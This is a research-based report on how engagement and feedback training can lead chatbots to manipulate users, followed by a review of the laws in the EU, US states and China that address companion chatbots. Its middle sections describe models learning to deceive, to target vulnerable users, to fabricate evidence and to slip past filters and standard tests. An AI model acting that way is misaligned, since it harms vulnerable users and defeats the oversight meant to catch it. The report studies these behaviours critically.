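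Commercial pressure has pushed OpenAI to seek higher usage. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo does not prove that OpenAI trained its models to encourage return visits, because a company can also reach such a goal by adding features or attracting new customers.

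As it prepared to sell advertising in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". According to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), this would be the hardest of its advertising pledges to keep. Advertising makes the pledge more costly because longer visits can bring in more ad revenue, whereas subscribers pay the same however long they stay. Read literally, the pledge still allows OpenAI to optimise for the number of visits.

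In its accounts of the 2025 update, OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave the thumbs-up signal. It also does not make clear whether it has ever used predicted return visits as a reward in training, or only to compare finished versions. In August 2025 the company said it had changed how it uses feedback but did not describe the change.

Meta's researchers have been much more open. Nie and colleagues state that their goal was to increase engagement, and they report their methods, failures and results. But they do not specify whether they measured use in minutes, messages or something else. They also report no measure of whether people who talked more to Meta's characters were better off.

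The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from press reports. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the company released sexualised AI companions as part of a push to make its chatbot Grok more popular, and ignored internal warnings. According to ForkLog's summary of the investigation, Musk also gave staff a new target, "user activity seconds". This measures time spent, which OpenAI says it does not optimise for. The reports do not establish whether xAI also used the target as a reward signal in training.

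Even less is public about how some companion chatbots, whose product is the user's attachment, are trained. Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companion services, "opaque". Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and in 2020 OpenAI employees argued over whether to allow this, because some users were relying on their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and thought the arrangement was risky, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The two companies eventually stopped working together.

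## Experiments on whether models learn to manipulate users, 2024 to 2026

Several experiments show that training a model to win approval or change minds can produce manipulation that nobody intended. An audit of popular companion apps also found manipulative replies, but no published study has shown that engagement training, the suspected cause, produced them.

### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

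Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users, because an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

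In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users, and the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as good and the worst-rated as bad. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the good ones and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round. The algorithm suits feedback from the public because it can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, whereas many other methods require someone to compare two replies to the same message.

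The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or use violence | Encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on carrying it out |
| Travel and other bookings | Not hearing that a booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
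| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead, which the simulated user then enjoyed | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all the settings, except that some of its advice on harmful actions was poor and it tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, harmful replies became common, and they grew more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

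### Singling out two users in a hundred

Because most people would not praise a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a small share of users who rewarded such encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the text for the others implied that they made their own decisions. Even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sound advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the statement that these users were gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

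An example with invented ratings between 0 and 1 shows why training favours this behaviour.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating from the 98% | Average rating from the 2% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the overall average rating by only 0.012, which a company might not notice. But encouragement triples the rating in conversations with vulnerable users, and the chatbot can learn to encourage them without changing its replies to anyone else. This resembles Papaya's tailored bots, which gave wins to selected players, except that no employee had to decide which users to target.

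Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests are even less likely to catch the behaviour, because their questions do not contain the cues that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Even the chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse.

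One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in some settings, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a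 false confirmation, but they might never suspect that a remark about the weather was manipulative.

Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. The researchers asked a chatbot, trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable, to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so someone checking the scratchpad for an admission of bad intent would usually not have found one.

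### What simulated users can and cannot show

These experiments show that a common kind of training can make a well-behaved model manipulative when manipulation earns better ratings, even if nobody wants this or instructs the model to do it. The users were artificial, but that matters little for this conclusion because the training algorithm receives only conversations and scores, whoever produces them.

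The experiments cannot show how often real people reward manipulation, because the researchers told the simulated users what to like. They acknowledge that the setting in which users enjoy harmful actions is unrealistic if it applies to everyone. Vulnerability may also be harder to detect in real people than in a sentence of background text, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has more information to use.

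Real feedback is also much rarer. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, users put a heart on about one reply in 1,000. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted at the same rate, they would supply about two hearts for every 100,000 replies. A small company might never collect enough hearts to train a chatbot to target these users, but a service that sends a billion replies would collect about 20,000 from them.

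The conversations were also short, with only one or two chatbot replies. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. The study therefore provides little evidence about the manipulation people may fear most from a companion chatbot, which would build dependence over weeks.

### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

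One objection to this research is that the simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers had designed them to. El and Zou avoided this problem in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by letting a simulated audience choose whichever message it preferred. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

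For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and picked one. In the first, simpler method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience had picked. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results of the second method. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

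| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

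Deception increased in five of the six cases, by widely varying amounts. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. One post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the article had reported at least 78. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rose 40%, from about nine to about 13, but the model hardly sold any better. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less deceptive.

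The abstract makes the results look more dramatic because it combines figures from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from the other one.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average. Election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

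Training on a simulated audience did make the Llama model more persuasive to real people. In a test, they preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. But misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, too little to explain a six-point lead over an even split. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Deception was apparently a side effect of the sales training, and the model could have kept most of its gains without it.

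The simulated audience could not look anything up, whereas real customers can read reviews or return a product that does not match its description. If the company included returns in the reward, training might make the model more honest.

### Training a prosecutor

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used simulated trials, in which invented facts are easier to identify than misleading claims in a sales pitch. The trials were based on 1,221 criminal cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence the prosecutor cited was a fabrication.

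The reward was essentially the change in the juror's belief. If the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt and ended at 90%, the prosecutor earned 0.8. After 100 steps of training against such a sceptical juror, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's belief to 96% on average, compared with 59% before training. It made more than six fabricated claims per case, up from about one, and used over 25% more kinds of manipulative strategies, such as distorting evidence or pressuring the juror to change their mind. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

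Logical argument, an honest method, was also among the strategies associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication, so training did not favor it.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. Models that had received more training accepted such claims as genuine evidence more often, so some of the fabrication may have been confusion rather than deliberate deception. A company that checked only for statements its model recognised as false could miss much of the fabrication.

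The obvious remedies did not work well alone:

- Giving the model a list of forbidden strategies reduced their use at first, but the effect faded with training. The model sometimes noted in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it.
- Training the model to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at spotting them when asked, but it used about as many manipulative strategies as before.
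- Showing it honest examples before the main training helped at the start, but it soon returned to manipulation if the reward still depended only on the juror's belief.

Changing the reward was more effective. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of manipulative strategy the model used in a case, so a strategy was worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty worked best when combined with the list of strategies and honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. This combination reduced the number of manipulative strategies by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. The models still became more persuasive, but less so than without the penalty.

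The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions such as fabrication, and its design may partly explain why. It counted each kind of strategy only once per case, so a prosecutor that had invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. The same model also identified manipulative strategies in both training and the final evaluation, so a prosecutor could score well partly by learning which tactics that model missed, as the booking chatbot did with its filter.

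These three studies are strong evidence that rewarding a model for its effect on people can produce manipulation. None of them used session length or return visits as the reward, so they did not test engagement training directly. It is reasonable to infer that their results apply there, because experiments with companion chatbots have shown that manipulation can raise those numbers too.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

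De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye to the chatbot, instead of just closing the app, in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations on some services. A goodbye is a signal to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

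The researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They ran this 200 times per app, and two people classified the companions' replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
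| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%, the figure the researchers emphasise. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming the companion would suffer, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the companion physically holding the user back. If people say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations on the first five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations on those apps would include a manipulative reply.

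The audit is good evidence that these apps produced manipulative replies in 2025, because the researchers collected the replies from the actual products. The percentages are less certain to hold in ordinary use, because the simulated user had spoken only briefly with each companion and, on three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might get different replies.

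To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral farewell in that experiment was slightly different.

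| Companion's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
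| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Hinting at something more to say worked best, and people who received this hint sent more than 14 times as many messages as those who got the neutral reply. They stayed because they were curious, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not require an emotional bond.

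The extra time was short, and staying was easy for participants because they had already set aside time for a paid study. It is unclear how long the same replies would keep someone who needs to sleep or go to work.

Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave, though a company that counts messages would record them as engagement. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and about three quarters of the participants repeated that they were going. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. Others were annoyed or alarmed, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

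People's later reactions depended on the tactic. Those who read that the companion grabbed the user's arm or existed only for the user were much more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally responsible. Those who read that the companion hinted it had more to say were no more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral farewell, although they rated the hint as more manipulative. After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy or possessive.

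All five tactics would help a company that trains its chatbot to increase the number of messages. Training for retention over several months might eliminate the crude tactics, because they drive people away, but the hint would survive. Measuring engagement over a longer period could therefore leave the manipulation that users object to least.

### Whether people notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues tested how well people recognise manipulation in chatbot replies. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all adults under 30. Each participant looked at 11 situations, each with two possible replies. One of the two contained a dark pattern, a design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make.

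Thirty-one participants noticed when a chatbot promoted particular brands or started a sexual role-play with a child. Only 19 noticed when it padded an answer to prolong the conversation, and 17 when it flattered the user excessively. Participants often mistook flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. People probably notice less in daily life, where nobody shows them a neutral reply for comparison or asks whether anything seems manipulative.

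In 18.4% of the cases where participants recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred the reply that contained it. Some enjoyed the compliments even though they did not entirely believe them. The sample was small and young, so this percentage may not apply to other users. But the finding supports an assumption behind the experiments by Williams and colleagues, that at least some real people will give good ratings to replies that manipulate them.

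The largest experiment with human participants found that how obviously a model manipulates people is a poor guide to how much it influences them. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund. They also told it to use manipulative techniques in one version, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts in the other.

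In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the instructions called for one, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the hidden goal. These techniques included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

In conversations about policy and investments, both versions of the model generally influenced people's beliefs more than the cards did, but their effects usually did not differ significantly from each other, even though one version manipulated more. The model was least effective on health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while attacks on other groups were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

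The study tested a model that followed instructions, not one trained on engagement, and it did not cover companionship. But it shows that a capable model can start using manipulative techniques when someone merely gives it a goal users cannot see. It also shows why counting manipulative phrases is not enough to measure harm. A chatbot that mentions having something else to say might pass such a count yet keep users longer than one that begs them to stay.

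### Did engagement training cause the manipulative farewells?

Whether the farewells count as hidden outcome manipulation depends on why the companion produces them. A companion that begs someone to stay applies pressure openly, like Klenk's parent who guilt-trips a daughter. But users cannot see whether the company has made such replies more likely because they increase use.

Engagement training could plausibly teach a chatbot to use hooks when users say goodbye. The simplest labels that Chai Research used in 2023 counted a reply as good if the user sent another message. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell, so at most 23% of them sent any. A system trained on those labels would learn that users usually don't reply to a polite goodbye but often reply to a hook.

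But several other explanations fit the audit. Language models learn from novels and online role-play, in which lovers often plead with each other not to go. On some apps, users write the descriptions of the characters, and a character described as jealous may object when someone leaves. A company could also instruct its chatbot to keep conversations going. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and unplanned effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, without settling on one.

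The differences between apps also do not show whether engagement training causes manipulative farewells. Of the five companies, Chai has published the clearest account of engagement training, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells. Training could still be a cause, because Chai may have changed its methods between 2023 and the audit, and the other companies may have trained their apps more aggressively without disclosing it. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, but it differs from the others in both purpose and business, so its result cannot be attributed to training alone.

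The direction of the effect also depends on which signal is rewarded. Training on heart reactions, for example, made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often. Other kinds of engagement training could make a chatbot say goodbye less often.

In 2023 a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues write that the chatbot's behaviour in published screenshots looks consistent with their experiments and "could have resulted from" the company's engagement training. They did not have access to the model or its training data.

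The best evidence of a causal link between training and behavior in a real product comes from GPT-4o. OpenAI believed that a reward based on users' clicks had helped make the model sycophantic. For companion apps, it is plausible but unproven that engagement training caused the manipulative replies to users' farewells.

A company could cheaply test whether engagement training makes its chatbot more manipulative. It would say goodbye 200 times to the version from just before the training and 200 times to the version from just after, using the same characters and instructions. If training had raised the rate of manipulative replies from 10% to 20%, this test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. De Freitas and colleagues also said goodbye 200 times to each app, but they could test only publicly released versions.

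## Laws and lawsuits on chatbots that hold their users, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has established why companion apps discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye, and the cause can matter in law. Some rules apply only if a company meant to keep people talking, while others apply whenever a chatbot's behaviour is likely to have a harmful effect, even if the chatbot learned that behaviour in training. Several of the first laws on companion chatbots restrict neither deliberate efforts to keep people talking nor behaviour likely to have a harmful effect. They mainly require reminders that the user is talking to a machine, and a procedure for users who mention suicide.

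Writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found that very few countries had proposed laws on AI companions and that the EU had no specific framework for them. The European Commission has since proposed two laws that would apply to AI companions.

| Law or proposal | What it restricts | Could it cover learned behaviour? | What users or officials receive | Status in December 2026 |
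|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1) | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Yes, in the Commission's view | Nothing under this article | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Designs and behaviour likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Yes, though it does not mention training | An easy way for minors to opt out of embedded chatbots | Proposed |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Features that encourage compulsive use | Probably, if the company could foresee the effect | An off switch for users | Proposed |
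| New York's companion law | No engagement techniques | No | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | No engagement techniques | No | Similar notices, and reports to the state from July 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Manipulative engagement techniques used on minors | Probably | Notices to users | Takes effect in January 2027 |
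| China's rules on human-like AI | Inducing dependence and obstructing a user who wants to leave | Probably | Reminders to users, safety assessments for officials | In force since July 2026 |

### The AI Act's threshold of significant harm

Article 5(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans two kinds of manipulation. Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

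To prove a breach of point (a), a regulator must identify a banned technique. It must also show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The article applies to systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude a chatbot that learned to manipulate by accident. In guidelines published in February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the Commission took the view that a system can be covered even if nobody intended it to manipulate, for example because it learned to game human feedback, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did.

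The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion chatbot that hinted it had more to say kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. At three times a day, that adds up to about 25 hours a year. A regulator would struggle to call that significant harm on its own. The guidelines let it consider cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected, so it would have a better case if users had lost sleep for months or withdrawn from their friends. It would then have to separate the effects of the manipulation from those of the loneliness that may have led them to the app.

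BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls the act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Commission's first mandatory review of Article 5, published on 20 May 2026, found no need for amendments yet but marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring.

A separate part of the AI Act now requires companies to make clear that a user is talking to a machine, as News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* explains. This prevents one kind of deception but probably does little about engagement techniques, since the hint in the farewell experiment worked even though participants knew they were chatting with an AI companion.

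### Emotional dependence in the EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 to make online services safer for minors. Under Article 14, companies would have to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots if minors can access them, according to Roeingh (2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

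It makes sense to cover both AI companions and ordinary chatbots that people use for companionship. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a commission report from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, concluded that policy should not distinguish between the two, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. A teenager who confides in a homework assistant every night may become as attached to it as to a chatbot sold as a friend.

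Article 14 would also impose more specific duties:

- A chatbot could not by default reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Companies would have to assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small companies would be exempt from the later monitoring.
- A social network, video platform or game could not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

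The small-company exemption could matter a good deal, because a small team can run a companion app that many children use, and dependence on the app may appear only after months of conversation. The EU generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

Roeingh criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing model training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. Learned behaviour can still breach the article, because the duty concerns what a system is likely to do to a child. A company could not defend a clinging chatbot by saying that nobody had programmed it to cling. But such behaviour is hard to find. A company could test the finished chatbot with a few short conversations, miss the behaviour, and never examine whether training had rewarded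 messages that keep children talking.

The limit on memory would remove some of the information a chatbot could use to deepen a child's attachment. But a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts from the night before could miss a crisis, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. The limit also would not stop a chatbot from singling out vulnerable users by cues within one conversation, as the chatbots in the study by Williams and colleagues did.

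The hardest question is when comfort becomes dependence. A child may return to a companion chatbot every day without obvious harm. Roeingh sees a stronger sign of dependence when the chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The first two resemble tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, so a regulator could start with those without deciding how much attachment is healthy.

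### An off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, still a proposal, would protect adults too. Its Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). This act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

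A draft leaked two days before publication gave more detail on AI. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), the draft covered systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting, and gave users the right to switch such features off.

The European Commission's proposal covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use and those it could reasonably foresee would do so, which makes it well suited to behaviour that a chatbot learned without anyone intending it. A company that rewards a chatbot whenever the user sends another message would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the chatbot learning to delay goodbyes, particularly now that researchers have published experiments on how well such delays work. It would have a better defence if the behaviour came from novels in the training data and the company had tested for it without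 finding it.

An off switch is harder to build for a chatbot's learned tendencies than for autoplay. A company can stop the next video from loading with one setting, but if training has made all of a chatbot's replies slightly more flattering, there is no separate feature to turn off. The company would have to run a second version of the model or give the first one different instructions, then check that the change worked. Disabling only the chatbot's notifications would not change its replies.

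Domínguez de Olazábal objects more generally that the act leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring attention-maximising features to be off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed action, so it does not show that most Europeans want the features off. But the objection is particularly strong for chatbots, because users who do not know that a chatbot was tuned to keep them talking have no reason to look for the setting that turns this off.

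Other parts of the proposal could help. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the act's new digital rules, which should stop a company from hiding the switch. The Commission could also update Article 17 without a new law. The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a plea that makes someone stay could count as an unfair commercial practice even if she buys nothing. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to make clear that offering an off switch is no defence for a manipulative feature.

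The act would also change who counts as a vulnerable consumer. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the new test, which covers any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test is too strict, since loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Many users of a companion app may be lonely, but not so badly affected that a regulator could prove their judgment was impaired.

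### What American states require

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law does not restrict the methods chatbots use to keep people talking.

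California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also publish its procedure for conversations about suicide and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often it referred users to crisis services. By default, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours, though a child who talks to a companion for 40 minutes, four times a day, might never see the reminder.

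Earlier drafts went much further. They would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging people to use it more. They would also have required regular outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions. The clause on encouraging use was too broad, since a chatbot can also increase use by giving better answers. Legislators could have narrowed it to techniques that pressure or mislead people, but they kept no rule on engagement.

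SB 243 lets people sue for an injury caused by a violation, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026) stresses in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they need not wait for a regulator. But they can sue only over the duties that remain in the law, so a user whose companion chatbot begged him to stay would have to rely on another law.

California came closer to regulating the training objective in another bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. These included putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, and optimising engagement in a way that overrode safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it could ban minors from using companion chatbots altogether.

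Some states returned to engagement techniques in 2026. Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Its examples include excessive praise, prompts to return for companionship, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave. These cover much of what the audit of companion apps found, but might not cover a chatbot that only hints it has more to say. The duty to take reasonable measures probably covers learned behaviour, since a company that never tested how its chatbot responds to goodbyes would struggle to show that it had taken any.

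Oregon's SB 1546, which also takes effect in January 2027, addresses rewards given to minors at varying intervals, much like the provision that California dropped. Idaho's 2026 law is narrower because it prohibits unpredictable rewards only if the operator intends them to increase engagement. If an optimiser produced a pattern of unpredictable rewards without anyone asking for it, the operator could argue that it had no such intent. That argument would weaken once its staff had seen the pattern in test results and left it in place.

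Two bills in Congress take different approaches. The Addictive Design Act, introduced in July 2026, would penalise companies that offer young people chatbots with particular features. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) lists typing bubbles, avatars, memory of personal information, conversations longer than two hours, and demands for payment or further engagement before a conversation can continue. Officials could check for most of these in minutes. But the bill would penalise a company for offering children a harmless tutor with a cartoon face, and it could miss a plain text chatbot that had learned to flatter them.

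The CHATBOT Act, introduced by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April, would instead have parents customise their children's use of chatbots. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) calls the bill flawed but supports this approach, because families differ and broad bans treat them all alike. The argument is persuasive for time limits or sexual content, which parents can understand and set limits on. It is weaker for hidden tuning, which users often miss and parents who never read the replies are even less likely to notice.

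### China, Britain and Australia

China has the broadest rules now in force. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction services in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures prohibit providers from manipulating users emotionally or inducing dependence, and from offering minors virtual relatives or partners. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and must not obstruct anyone who wants to leave.

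The rule on leaving applies to adults as well as children. A companion chatbot that does not let a user end a conversation would clearly break it. It is less certain whether a reply hinting that there is more to say obstructs users, since they can still close the app. The rules apply to what the service does, so a provider probably could not excuse a manipulative reply by saying that training produced it by accident. Large services must also send the authorities a safety assessment, which lets officials ask how a chatbot works before users complain. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials use these powers.

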